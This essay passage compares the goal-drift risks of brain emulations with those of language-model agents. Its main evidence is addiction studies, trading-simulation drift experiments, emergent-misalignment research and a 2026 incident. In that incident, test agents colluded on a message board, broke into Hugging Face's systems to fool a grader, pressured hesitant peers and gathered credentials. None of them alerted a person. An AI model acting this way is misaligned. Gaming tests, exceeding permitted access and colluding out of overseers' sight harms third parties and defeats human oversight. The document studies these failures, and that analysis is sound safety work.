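The model also predicted that blocking would not occur with cocaine. If an animal has learned that a light predicts food, and a tone then accompanies the light, it usually learns little about the tone, because the light already predicts the food and there is no error to learn from. This effect is called blocking. But if cocaine always produces an error, an animal given cocaine instead of food should learn about the tone as well. In 2007 Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this and found normal blocking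 with cocaine, contrary to the prediction.

Marks and colleagues (2010) tested the claim that every dose makes the drug more valuable. They trained rats to press two levers that gave equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. On Redish's model, the remaining lever should have gained value, because even a small dose adds to the error. A rat that compares what it gets with what it expected should instead value the lever less. The results did not fit Redish's model.

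Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders*, suspected that the model might apply only to some animals. All their rats showed blocking with food, and most showed it with nicotine, but the rats that responded most strongly to nicotine did not, as Redish had predicted. This result preserves part of the theory but makes it harder to refute, because a defender can now dismiss a negative result by saying that too few of the animals were susceptible. To prevent this, researchers would need to identify the susceptible animals before running the blocking test.

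Other theorists changed the model instead. *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) added the idea that long-term use raises the level of reward the brain treats as normal. The revised model predicts blocking with cocaine, as Panlilio found, and still explains why animals seek the drug despite punishment.

Drugs may also distort learning in a quite different way. In *A neuronal mechanism underlying decision-making deficits during hyperdopaminergic states*, researchers gave animals cocaine or amphetamine and fitted a learning model with one rate for wins and another for losses. The drugs sharply reduced learning from losses but left learning from wins unchanged. This could make a bad bet attractive without any runaway growth. Suppose a bet pays 1 with a probability of 0.4 and loses 1 otherwise, so its average value is −0.2. A learner who gives wins and losses equal weight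 will settle on about −0.2 and stop betting. If it learns only a quarter as fast from disappointments, its estimate settles where

$$0.4\,(1 - V) = \tfrac{1}{4} \times 0.6\,(V + 1)$$

which gives $V \approx 0.45$. It will keep playing a game that loses money on average.

Brain scans of people don't clearly support Redish either. Rutgers University's *Amid Cocaine Addiction, the Brain Struggles* reports that cocaine addiction dampens the error signal. The dampening may result from years of use, whereas Redish's extra signal occurs when someone takes the drug, so both could be right. Gambling is a bigger problem for the 2004 model, which, as *Disordered gambling* points out, seems to make addiction a special property of drugs. Redish and colleagues later modelled gambling separately. Their simulated gamblers learned from a win that the game was valuable, but treated a loss as a sign that they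 were in a different situation, so losses never lowered their estimate of the game's value.

By 2021 Redish regarded addiction as a symptom with many possible causes. Some of the evidence comes from rats whose preferences depend on the test. In one test, a rat must press a lever once for the first dose, twice for the second, four times for the third, and so on. Rats work harder for cocaine in this test than for saccharin, a sweetener. But when Serge Ahmed's laboratory let the same rats choose between two levers, they reliably took the saccharin. Redish thinks the first test probably relies on habit and the second on planning, and that the two systems value cocaine differently. A later study found a minority of rats that chose cocaine even when saccharin was available. An emulation might likewise pass one test of its goals and fail another without having changed.

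The original model is therefore doubtful as a general account of cocaine addiction. It still shows how a fault in learning could greatly change a person's behaviour without altering their other values, and the nicotine experiment suggests that something similar may happen in some animals.

Taking the drug away may not undo what the brain has learned. In Redish's basic model, the value of a reward falls back to zero once the reward stops arriving. He acknowledged that real animals don't work this way, since a habit that seems to have died out can come back. So correcting an emulation's faulty learning rule might not remove the desires the emulation had already picked up. The owner might have to restore a copy saved before the fault took effect.

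### Ability and restraint in patients

None of these patients became generally better at getting what they wanted. A compulsive gambler loses money, and the schoolteacher soon got into trouble with the law. Brain damage often harms planning and self-control, which makes an elaborate crime harder. Most errors in an emulation would probably harm the same abilities, and its owner would delete or repair the emulation. The cases that matter most for strong AI are those in which a goal changes but ability survives. Patients with compulsions caused by agonists come closer to that than most, but they had a serious brain disease, and the drug did not make them cleverer.

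Other people can also stop a patient. A wife can take away the credit card, a doctor can lower the dose, and the police can make an arrest. The patient has to sleep, can gamble in only one casino at a time, and eventually runs out of money. An emulated manager with a company's accounts and a thousand copies of itself might have far fewer limits, so the same compulsion could do much more damage than ruining one family.

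The proportion of DOMINION's 3,090 patients who were affected is also a poor guide to how many copies of one volunteer would be. The patients were different people, but the copies would share the volunteer's susceptibility, so the same fault in their dopamine receptors might turn nearly all of them into gamblers, or none.

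## Experiments and incidents with AI agents not modelled on the brain

Researchers can rerun an AI agent from the same starting point with one condition changed, which doctors can't do to test a different drug dose on a patient. Most of the agents researchers study are large language models with access to tools, such as programs for trading shares or running code.

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. It also depends on its context, the text the model is working from, which includes its instructions, its earlier actions and their results. During a job, the weights normally stay fixed while the context grows. If an agent starts pursuing a different goal halfway through, the cause is usually something it has read or written, and its owner can restore the original behaviour by deleting that text and starting again. Training changes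 the weights, which affects every later job, and the owner can undo that only by further training or by restoring an earlier copy.

### Drift during a long task

Arike and colleagues ran their trading simulation with four language models as portfolio managers. They instructed each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and no stock served both goals. Every simulated quarter, each agent received new prices and bought or sold shares.

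The researchers pressured the agent with news about more successful competitors and emails from unhappy clients and staff, but no message directly ordered it to change course. Appeals to the agent's helpfulness worked better than blunt demands. In one email, for example, the sender argued that an agent meant to cut emissions could help pension funds by making more money.

When the instructions simply stated that the goal was profit, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, meaning that pressure cut the share of the budget going into profitable stocks by 51 to 93 percentage points. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. When the goal was to cut emissions, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Drift fell greatly in every model when the instructions called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other completely.

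The high scores may therefore exaggerate the problem. A human manager told only to maximise profits, who then received months of emails from clients about emissions, might reasonably conclude that the firm's priorities had changed.

A harder test used only the stricter instructions. The agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then switch to cutting emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. Three of the four models drifted substantially, and they drifted more the longer they had pursued profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept buying the right stocks in all 240 of its runs, some of which had a profit phase of 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

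Agents were more likely to keep old stocks they should have sold than to buy new ones they should have avoided. Arike and colleagues scored failures to sell separately. An agent scores 0.4 for inaction if high-emission stocks make up 40% of its final portfolio and it would have held none without the profit phase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted slightly in this way in the hardest runs.

At the end of each run, the researchers asked the agent to state its goal. The models that drifted most were also the most likely to state the wrong goal. In Redish's model, by contrast, an observer would learn nothing about the drug from a user's stated love for their children.

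To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the record of the profit phase with one meaningless word repeated to the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions couldn't explain it. They then replaced the agent's past replies with random strings. An agent that copied these would produce nonsense and fail to trade. The agents drifted more when the record of nonsense was longer, which suggests that agents continue the patterns in their own past behaviour. The researchers call the evidence suggestive because most of the correlations with drift in the original test weren't statistically significant.

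### Newer models and inherited drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, gave a similar test to models released in 2025. They changed the score so that an agent could recover from a mistake. If $S$ is the money in stocks that fit the goal, $M$ the money in stocks that don't, and $T$ the total budget, drift at any moment is

$$0.5 - 0.5 \times \frac{S - M}{T}$$

Suppose an agent gets \$1 million a quarter, buys the wrong stocks for ten quarters, then sells them all and invests correctly for another twenty. Counting the \$10 million from the sale, it has had \$40 million to invest and has put \$10 million of that into the wrong stocks, so the older score would be 0.25 at the end. The new score would be zero.

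All the newer models kept to the goal of making a profit through 30 quarters of pressure, apart from brief fluctuations. The researchers then gave each one a record in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and asked it to carry on for ten more quarters. In another experiment, they let a model pursue profit for 15 quarters and then rewrote its instructions so that the goal was to cut emissions. ("Thinking" versions write out their reasoning before they act.)

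| Model | After taking over a drifted record | After the goal was reversed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Returned to the right goal | Switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Continued the drift | Switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Identified the right goal but struggled to follow it | Switched |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Usually drifted to some extent | Kept the old goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Identified the right goal but struggled to follow it | Switched |
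| Qwen3-235B | Continued the drift | Kept the old goal |

An agent that resists pressure may therefore still fail to notice that the work it has taken over is already off course. The results varied a lot from run to run, and each experiment had only ten runs per model.

Some apparent drift was confusion. GPT-5-mini followed its goal consistently only after Menon and colleagues stated explicitly that the budget included the stocks the agent already held. They also tested whether agents that obey their original instructions over a contradictory user message are less prone to drift. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini did well at both obeying the original instructions and resisting drift. Qwen3 came next in obedience but readily inherited drift, so obedience was a poor predictor of drift.

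A second simulation put agents in charge of the queue in an emergency room. Their instructions were to put insured patients first. Hospital staff urged them to treat the sickest first, and critically ill patients died in the queue. Many people would want an agent to drift from its instructions in this case. Menon and colleagues found preliminary signs that agents could inherit drift here too, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the setting.

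### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow task could change its behaviour in unrelated areas. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes how they gave a language model extra training on code with security flaws. Afterwards, the model gave troubling answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and society. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It differs from a jailbreak, in which a user tricks a model into dropping its safeguards, because the retrained model may still refuse a direct request for something harmful.

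Other researchers have produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. It appeared in three families of models, and a very small addition to a model's weights was enough to cause it. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* reports a similar effect without retraining, from changing the model's internal activity while it runs, which is more like giving a person a drug than teaching them something.

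Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for the cause in the training process, the original model and the training data. They first varied the training schedule to see whether another schedule could teach the narrow task equally well without the broader change, and found no strong example. The effect is therefore less likely to be specific to one schedule, though a different training method might still avoid it. Some researchers are trying to prevent the effect by penalising changes to the model's other answers during training.

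How the retrained models behaved also depended on the original model. They behaved badly on some questions and not on others, and the original model's internal activity on a question helped predict how bad the answer would be after retraining. Similarly, the Parkinson's patients were more likely to develop compulsions if they had been impulsive before they fell ill.

Zhang and colleagues compared the model's internal activity before and after retraining and found that it had shifted in similar directions on the training examples and on the unrelated test questions. One explanation is that the model uses some of the same internal processes for both, so training can't easily change one without the other. The similar shifts fit this explanation but don't prove it, since they might accompany the bad answers without causing them.

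### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to break into software through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another.

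Some of the tasks were impossible because the specified weakness gave no way to reach the flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident, 93% were among those 198.

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI hadn't planned to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

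In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. In August, however, METR concluded that they seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated grader worked. The agents on the message board had already worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they expected the grader to check whether they had used the specified weakness, so they looked for a way to fool it. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

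The evidence for this comes mostly from the agents' messages and their written reasoning, the text a model produces as it decides what to do. METR found that of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts. It judged the grader to be the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or attempts for about 30%.

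METR calls its answers preliminary. There was far too much text for three people to read, so AI systems did most of the analysis, and METR didn't check their classifications in detail. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It worried that the model's summaries were too charitable and couldn't rule out that the model had been deliberately misleading. The general finding that agents were trying to fool the grader seems fairly secure, because it also fits the projects they organised on the message board. The 60% and 30% figures are much less reliable, because METR found the two motives hard to tell apart.

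The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it", and decided to continue. A few held back, including one that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. But METR found no agent that tried to alert a person, and only a handful that considered it.

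The attack on Hugging Face resembled the factory's choice of plan B, because the agents gave too little weight to the harm they had to do to get a passing score. It did not require a wish to hurt Hugging Face. According to Fortune, an employee who helped write the company's own account said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

### Drift, a wrong goal or harmful means

OpenAI instructed the agents to use only the specified weakness. The agents on the message board instead pursued a passing score by whatever means they could find. If they already had that goal when the test began, it was wrong from the start.

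There is some evidence that training contributed to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI found that during a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and test code and probed the limits of their tools. Training reinforced this behaviour, and OpenAI thinks this may have contributed to the incident. OpenAI's technical report also describes a training task in May that depended on a file the agent couldn't reach, so the agent left a note asking other agents to upload it. Unauthorised communication became more common as training went on. OpenAI believes it began when models that had learned to cooperate on some tasks started cooperating where they weren't supposed to.

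So the model's goals may well have drifted in its weights during training, before the July test began. This part of the explanation depends on OpenAI's own account, because METR's investigation didn't cover training.

The attack itself looks more like a fixed goal pursued by harmful means. The agents had been trying to fool the grader for days. When one of them found a way to get data out of Hugging Face, participation among agents on the message board rose from about 20% to more than 90% the same day. The agents had a new way to reach the same goal, as the factory system did when the new machine arrived.

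The agents were also wrong about the grader. If OpenAI had truthfully told them that it checked only the flag, most would probably have submitted the flag and stopped. Hugging Face would have been safe, but the agents would still have cheated, because their goal would have been the same.

Some agents seem to have drifted during the test. One wrote that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary", meaning that it had left its own task to help the group. Others volunteered for experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the other agents. But many of these volunteers thought they had already spoiled their chances of passing, so they had little to lose. OpenAI also describes agents that began collecting access and credentials for the group's general use, which resembles intrinsification, the pursuit of a means for its own sake.

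Agents could also pick up goals from one another. In one case, an agent hesitated because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The agents in Menon's experiment similarly inherited drift from a record of someone else's work.

The agents probably came out of training with a wrong goal and pursued it by increasingly harmful means. Drift during the test made this worse, but the attack could have happened without it.

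### Controlled tests compared with incidents

The trading simulation lets researchers change one thing and see whether drift increases. But it is a simple game with two opposing goals, and Arike and colleagues advise against using it to compare future models because it is too easy for capable ones.

A low drift score also wouldn't rule out an incident like the one at OpenAI in July, where the agents' refusal to give up was a large part of the problem. In the trading simulation, an agent that sticks to its goal under pressure counts as safe. Menon and colleagues argue that losing track of goals currently limits how much harm a deceptive agent can do. Never drifting would therefore make an agent with a bad goal more dangerous, though it would be useful in an agent with a good one.

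The incident shows what agents did when they could reach real tools and a real company, which a trading game can't show. But it was a single event without a control group, and the 700 agents weren't independent cases because they read one another's messages. OpenAI has also restricted access to the research model, so METR couldn't rerun the test with solvable tasks, or with an accurate description of the grader, to see which change would have prevented the attack.

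The rate of misbehaviour in the incident also depends on which agents are counted. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never found the message board, so only a small proportion took part in the attack. But of the 533 agents active on the board in the hours before and during the attack, more than 90% joined in. The overall proportion is more useful for estimating how often agents get into such a situation, and the proportion among active agents is more useful for predicting what they do once they are in it.

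More investigations would help separate causes that happened to coincide in July. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log them and to investigate the most serious, including how the agents' apparent motives arose from training.

### Relevance to emulations

An agent's memory of its job is mostly text, so Menon and colleagues could give one model another model's record and have it continue the work as if it had been doing it all along. An emulation would store its memories in its synapses, and nobody knows how to insert another person's memories there. Training on text also makes language models good at continuing patterns, and this is the leading explanation for the drift in the trading simulation. People form habits too, but in a different way. The drift scores therefore can't predict how fast an emulation's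 goals would change.

Some drift in language models is also easier to fix, because deleting the text that caused it leaves the model's abilities intact. An emulation's owner would have to restore a saved copy and lose whatever the emulation had learned since then.

Another difference is that OpenAI's research model had been trained by reward to score well on tasks, whereas an emulated volunteer would start with decades of other concerns. Selecting copies by their results could narrow that difference, especially if cheating scored as well as good work.

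It is less clear whether the effects of narrow training would spread through an emulation as they do through a language model. Like language models, brains use some of the same circuits for many purposes, and Hanson suspects that a mind's values are mixed up with everything else it knows. But people can often limit what they learn to one setting; for example, a spy who lies for a living may be honest at home.

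The circumstances of the July incident could carry over more directly to emulations. Suppose an emulated accountant has to balance accounts that can't be balanced, expects to be deleted if it fails, and works among copies of itself that have started inventing figures. It could be tempted to join them even without a language model's memory or training. The copies might also give in together, as nearly all the agents on the message board did.

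OpenAI lists the lack of a safe way to give up as one cause of the incident. An emulation's owner could provide a safe way by letting the emulation report that a task is impossible, checking the claim, and not deleting the emulation if the claim is correct.

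## How the risks from emulations and from other AI systems differ

An emulated accountant and a language model might both invent figures to make the accounts balance, but their owners would have different chances of noticing and different ways of fixing the problem. The table compares both kinds of system with brain-inspired AI, and its last column mostly describes large language models.

| | Accurate emulation | Brain-inspired AI | Non-brain-like AI |
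|---|---|---|---|
| Source of goals | One person's brain and past | Rewards that its makers choose, acting on brain-like learning | Human writing, rewards in training, and instructions |
| Distance from human goals | Small at first | Possibly very large | Possibly very large, though imitating people narrows it |
| Causes of drift | Experience, selection among copies, modelling errors, edits | Continued learning from rewards | Further training, and text it reads or writes on the job |
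| Inspection | Familiar behaviour, tangled workings | Less familiar behaviour, tangled workings | Cheap to test, workings only partly understood |
| Resetting | Possible, but erases learning and may amount to killing someone | Possible, with the same loss and perhaps the same objection | Easy: delete the text or restore older weights |
| Growth in numbers | Slow at first, at 20,000 or more chips each | Unknown, but probably cheaper than emulation | Fast: companies already run many thousands of copies |

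### Goals at the start and later on

AI that isn't copied from a person could have a very wide range of goals. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) describes Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. Intelligence alone would therefore give a system built to make paperclips no reason to reject that goal. The thesis doesn't address how likely strange goals are. Language models learn from human writing, which probably makes the strangest goals less likely, but their developers still have to give them the right goals.

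Human values are hard to specify explicitly for a machine. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, asks how anyone would do this for fairness or happiness. The makers of an accurate emulation wouldn't have to, because the person being emulated already has some idea of both.

The main danger therefore comes later with an emulation than with a language model. A language model may have the wrong goal on the day its training ends, as OpenAI's research model probably did. Its weights then normally stay fixed, so a test on that day is some evidence of what it will do a year later in similar circumstances. An emulation of a decent person would probably do well on the same test on its first day, but it would keep learning, so the result would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave after ten years of managing its own copies.

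Eth plots the expected safety of AI systems against their similarity to a human brain as a J-shaped curve. Safety falls at first because a system that shares more of the brain's messiness is harder to align with any chosen values. It rises steeply only when the system is similar enough to also have the emulated person's compassion. The curve illustrates Eth's argument and is not based on measurements. But if its shape is right, a fairly good copy of a brain could be more dangerous than AI that isn't modeled on the brain at all.

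The first human emulation might be such a copy. Schons expects it to be a generic human brain, which Eth places somewhere between brain-inspired AI and a true emulation. Eth also thinks an emulation may tolerate small mistakes because brains withstand small disturbances. This argument is more convincing for thinking and speaking than for the slow learning rules.

Emulations would at least multiply slowly at first. If each one needed 20,000 of today's AI chips, a million chips could run about 50. By comparison, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the test that led to the July attack. If the price of computing halved every three years, the money that now rents a million chips would pay for about 8,000 emulations in 2048. A large company employs about that many people, but Salamon imagines billions of emulations.

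### Bostrom's reasons for and against emulation

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers three possible advantages of emulation and raises doubts about each. *Superintelligence 27*, from the reading group on his book, summarises the discussion.

Emulations may be easier to predict than other AI systems, because people have long experience of how human minds behave. But nobody has experience of edited human minds, and designers could build other kinds of AI to be easy to understand from the start.

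An emulation would also inherit human motives, but Bostrom argues that a copy might need to be more accurate to keep the original's values than to do useful work. A company could then have a marketable emulation before it could make one accurate enough to trust. He also doubts that human nature is a good template, since people are often unkind.

Finally, emulation might slow the transition from human-level AI to AI far beyond it. The first emulations might be faster and more numerous than people without being much cleverer, and they might need so much hardware that nobody could suddenly run huge numbers of them. A slower transition would give people more time to respond. It would also give competitors time to catch up, making it more likely that no single group ends up in control. Bostrom regards that as a drawback, and one reason to agree with him is that competing lineages would be under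 pressure to give up their values. The reading group's notes question whether the transition would be slow, since emulation could arrive abruptly.

Eth is more confident that people could stop a dangerous emulation. He points out that the world already contains billions of beings with human-level intelligence, and none has taken it over. This is only modest reassurance, because none of them could make a thousand copies of themselves.

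Bostrom worries about what researchers might build on the way to an accurate emulation. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), he compares developing brain-inspired AI to passing an exam by copying a classmate's answers. Engineers who borrow the brain's methods could succeed without understanding them, and would then struggle to predict how the system would behave as it became more intelligent. He expects emulation research to spill over into this kind of AI first, then produce a crude emulation with what he calls a "distorted human-ish mind", and only later an accurate one, which might be safe.

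Bostrom preferred AI that its designers understood deeply, ideally well enough to prove theorems about its behaviour. Companies instead train language models with enormous amounts of computing power and study the results afterwards. This is closer to another path that he called undesirable in the same article, in which brute force substitutes for understanding. His doubts about emulation therefore carry less weight now, because the main alternative is much less well understood than the one he hoped for. His objection to brain-inspired AI also applies to language models, although Byrnes gives a separate reason to fear a brain-like learner that lacks human social instincts.

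### Human faults in unfamiliar conditions

An accurate copy of a person would include the person's faults. Mineault and colleagues note that people wage war, favour those close to them and are easy to manipulate. They argue that even a copy of someone like Gandhi would raise hard questions about identity and values. They prefer to copy selected strengths of the brain, such as its capacity for cooperation. This would avoid deliberately reproducing human cruelty, but engineers would need to know which parts of the brain make cooperation reliable. If they guessed wrong, they could end up with the kind of brain-inspired AI that Bostrom fears.

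A commenter in *Superintelligence 27* suggested learning from elephants instead, since they don't hunt or make war. Another replied that elephants kill hundreds of people a year.

A review of Bostrom's book on the blog Bayesian Investor (2014) looks at people who have taken over large countries and concludes that a human-derived mind that conquered the world wouldn't be safe or friendly. The reviewer would still prefer it to an AI whose only goal was to maximise the number of smiley faces. Dictators are a biased sample, because most of them already wanted power. An emulation project could choose someone who didn't, though that wouldn't help if power itself changed the person.

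An emulation's human motives might also make some of the worst outcomes worse. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* argues that AI not copied from people would probably have less empathy than humans, partly because parenting played no role in its development. But it also argues that humans would probably be more sadistic than most AI systems. An AI built to make paperclips might kill everyone for materials, while a cruel emulation might keep its victims alive to hurt them. The essay gives figures for the suffering in many such scenarios but describes them as made up, so they can't show which kind of AI would cause more.

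In its profile *Whole brain emulation*, 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, thinks an emulation would probably start with the person's motives but questions whether they would survive in a "weird, alien digital environment". Choosing a good volunteer seems to help less with preserving good motives than with starting from them, because no candidate has lived as one of a thousand copies. A language model has no earlier life to lose, and its developers can train it in conditions similar to those it will work in. They can still get those conditions wrong, as OpenAI did when it gave its agents impossible tasks.

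### Inspection and testing

An emulation's owner could read the state of every simulated neuron, just as a language model's developer can read every weight. This access would not by itself reveal what either system was trying to do.

Eth and 80,000 Hours both think people's experience with human minds would help with emulations. Eth adds that psychologists and psychiatrists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies, so screening an emulation should be easier than screening an AI designed from scratch. This would be an advantage with an unedited copy of one person, but it would matter less if engineers had altered the copy or it had worked for a century, because psychiatrists have no experience with minds like that.

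Language models have other advantages. Researchers can give one model another's work history, read the reasoning it writes down, or change its internal activity and see what happens. Bradley and Saad cite a method for editing many of a model's stored facts at once. But they also note that experts disagree about how well researchers can interpret the most capable models, and about how much interpreting them would help with safety. Changing one narrow behaviour without affecting others is also hard, as the experiments on emergent misalignment showed.

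The clearest difference is the cost of repeating a test. If a fault appears in one run out of 1,000, testers need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because $0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$. If each run takes an hour and an emulation costs $40,000 an hour, the tests will cost $120 million. For a language model that costs $10 an hour, they will cost $30,000. The $10 rate is only an example, but the gap would have to shrink enormously before developers could test emulations as freely as they test language models today.

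Even 3,000 good test results wouldn't be convincing if the system knew it was being watched. Testers may have to persuade it that the situation is real, which in the case of an emulation means lying to a person.

### The case of Emma

In each of those 3,000 runs, testers would start a copy of a person, probably deceive it, and delete it. OpenMind does this to Emma on a much larger scale. Once she can think coherently, its engineers adjust and test her for about ten million subjective years, which takes just under two calendar years. They then test copies of her for about ten billion more subjective years.

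Bradley and Saad list ten ways the company plausibly wrongs her. It creates her for its own purposes, destroys unwanted versions of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, monitors her thoughts, exploits her labour, confines her, limits her abilities, and denies her any political say. They add that such an unusual mind might suffer in ways no human can imagine. A company could therefore answer all ten objections and still harm her badly.

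Some of these wrongs are also safety measures, which makes them hard to avoid. If OpenMind tells Emma that her escape is only a test, it won't learn what she would do if she really escaped. If it lets her think in private, she can plan a rebellion without its knowledge.

The company might try to compensate Emma by adding a lot of pleasure to her life. Bradley and Saad answer that earlier generosity towards a colleague doesn't excuse punching her in the nose. Copies also can't be compensated for one another, so a pleasant life for the final Emma does nothing for the versions the company deleted. Bradley and Saad expect customers to choose the cheaper Emma anyway, much as many shoppers choose cheaper meat from animals that had worse lives.

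OpenMind might instead argue that a less scrupulous company would otherwise get there first. This could be true, but if every company reasons this way, they create the race they are using as an excuse.

Engineers could also try to make Emma want the treatment. Bradley and Saad discuss an example from the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, a conscious probe designed to dive joyfully into the Sun. Even if building such a probe were acceptable, Emma's case would be different because she doesn't start out with the right values. Engineers have to train them into her, and that training is part of what needs justifying. Her later agreement can't count as consent to the training that produced it.

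An emulation of one volunteer might be easier to defend on this point. Emma is a composite of thousands of people, so nobody could agree on her behalf beforehand. A single volunteer could agree to deceptive tests before the scan, and the copy might remember agreeing. People join medical trials in which they may unknowingly receive a placebo. But they can leave those trials, whereas an emulation that can leave during a test is no longer under control. It is also doubtful that anyone can consent to the deletion of a copy that will want to live.

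Bradley and Saad argue that the testing would need a justification even if there were only a 1% chance that Emma has interests comparable to a human's, so they don't have to be certain that she is conscious. They think a lower estimate would be unreasonable. At 1%, ten billion years of testing would amount to an expected 100 million years of mistreatment. Someone who shares Ned Block's suspicion that consciousness depends on biology could put the chance below 1%, but would have to be very confident in that view.

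They conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating emulations until someone finds a decent way to make them safe.

This also affects the risk to everyone else. If a government forbids deceiving and deleting emulations, testers lose some of their best ways to detect drift. If it allows these practices, emulations that discover them have a motive to resist. Salamon thinks that repeatedly testing a person's copies could make emulation safer, but she too acknowledges that moral objections might prevent such testing.

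The moral problem would begin before the first human emulation, with animal emulations. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) regards their moral status as uncertain and proposes a principle of analogy for judging how researchers treat virtual animals. An emulated mouse that behaves as if it were in pain would presumably deserve some of the consideration a living mouse does.

### Whether other AI could be wronged in the same way

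Bradley and Saad extend the argument to a second imaginary system, Antony, a successor to today's language models. He has cameras and other sensors, acts through a body, and keeps learning from experience. His parts share information in the way global workspace theory requires for consciousness. Bradley and Saad think there is a realistic chance he has interests of his own. If so, deceiving, confining and deleting him would be wrong for much the same reasons.

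Experts take the possibility of conscious AI seriously. In a 2020 survey, about 50% of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards the view that future AI systems could be conscious, and 22% rejected or leaned against it. In a 2023 report, Patrick Butlin and colleagues judged that no AI system of the time was conscious, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that met the conditions suggested by leading theories. These opinions are not evidence that any particular system has feelings.

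Bradley and Saad concede that most successors to language models may lack any plausible necessary condition for consciousness. The worry is therefore weaker for an ordinary language model than for Emma, whose workings resemble those of beings known to suffer. It could be nearly as strong as in Emma's case for brain-inspired AI that copied the brain's machinery for reward and pain. Such a system might be able to suffer like a person without caring about the suffering of others.

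Making AI less like a human reduces the chance that it has interests, but also makes any harm to it harder to recognise. People know from experience that bereavement hurts, but nobody knows what, if anything, would hurt Antony.

Bradley and Saad tentatively suggest, among other remedies, a tax that rises both with the signs that a system has moral interests and with how badly its owner treats it. They would multiply the two, so an owner would pay nothing for using a system that showed no such signs. The tax could lead owners to treat emulations more humanely, but it would also make emulations more expensive to test than language models.

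### Two dangerous transitions

An emulation might be safe and still make the world more dangerous overall. If people later build more powerful AI by another method, they will face a second transition with its own risks.

Let $e$ be the chance that emulation causes a catastrophe, and $b$ the chance that later AI does if the world survives emulation. The total risk is

$$1 - (1-e)(1-b)$$

Suppose, purely for illustration, that building other AI directly carries a risk of 20% and emulation carries a risk of 5%. If $b$ is the risk from other AI built after emulation, and emulation did nothing to make that AI safer, $b$ would still be 20% and the total risk would rise to 24%. Developing emulation first reduces the total risk only if $b$ falls below about 15.8%, the solution to $0.95(1-b) = 0.80$. If $b$ fell to 10%, the total would be 14.5%.

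The threshold depends on both risks:

| Risk from emulation | Risk from building other AI directly | Later risk must fall below |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 15.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 11.1% |
| 20% | 20% | Impossible |
| 5% | 50% | 47.4% |

In the last row, reducing the later risk by less than three percentage points is enough to make emulation worthwhile. So emulation looks better when other AI looks more dangerous. This fits Bostrom's view, as *Superintelligence 27* reports it, that promoting emulation makes more sense for someone who doubts that people can learn to control AI.

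There are several reasons to expect $b$ to fall. Bostrom suggests that the second transition would be less explosive because emulations would already be fast and numerous, and that minds closer in ability to the new AI should be able to control it more easily. The group that first developed emulation might also gain a longer lead and feel less pressure to hurry.

Eth argues that a team of intelligent, ethical emulations would be best suited to work on AI safety. If they failed, ordinary humans probably would have too. The emulations could also supply human judgements much faster to AI systems that learn values from feedback. Eth expects the public to favour unusually ethical people for the first scans, though he concedes that in a competitive market, profit would probably have more influence on who gets copied.

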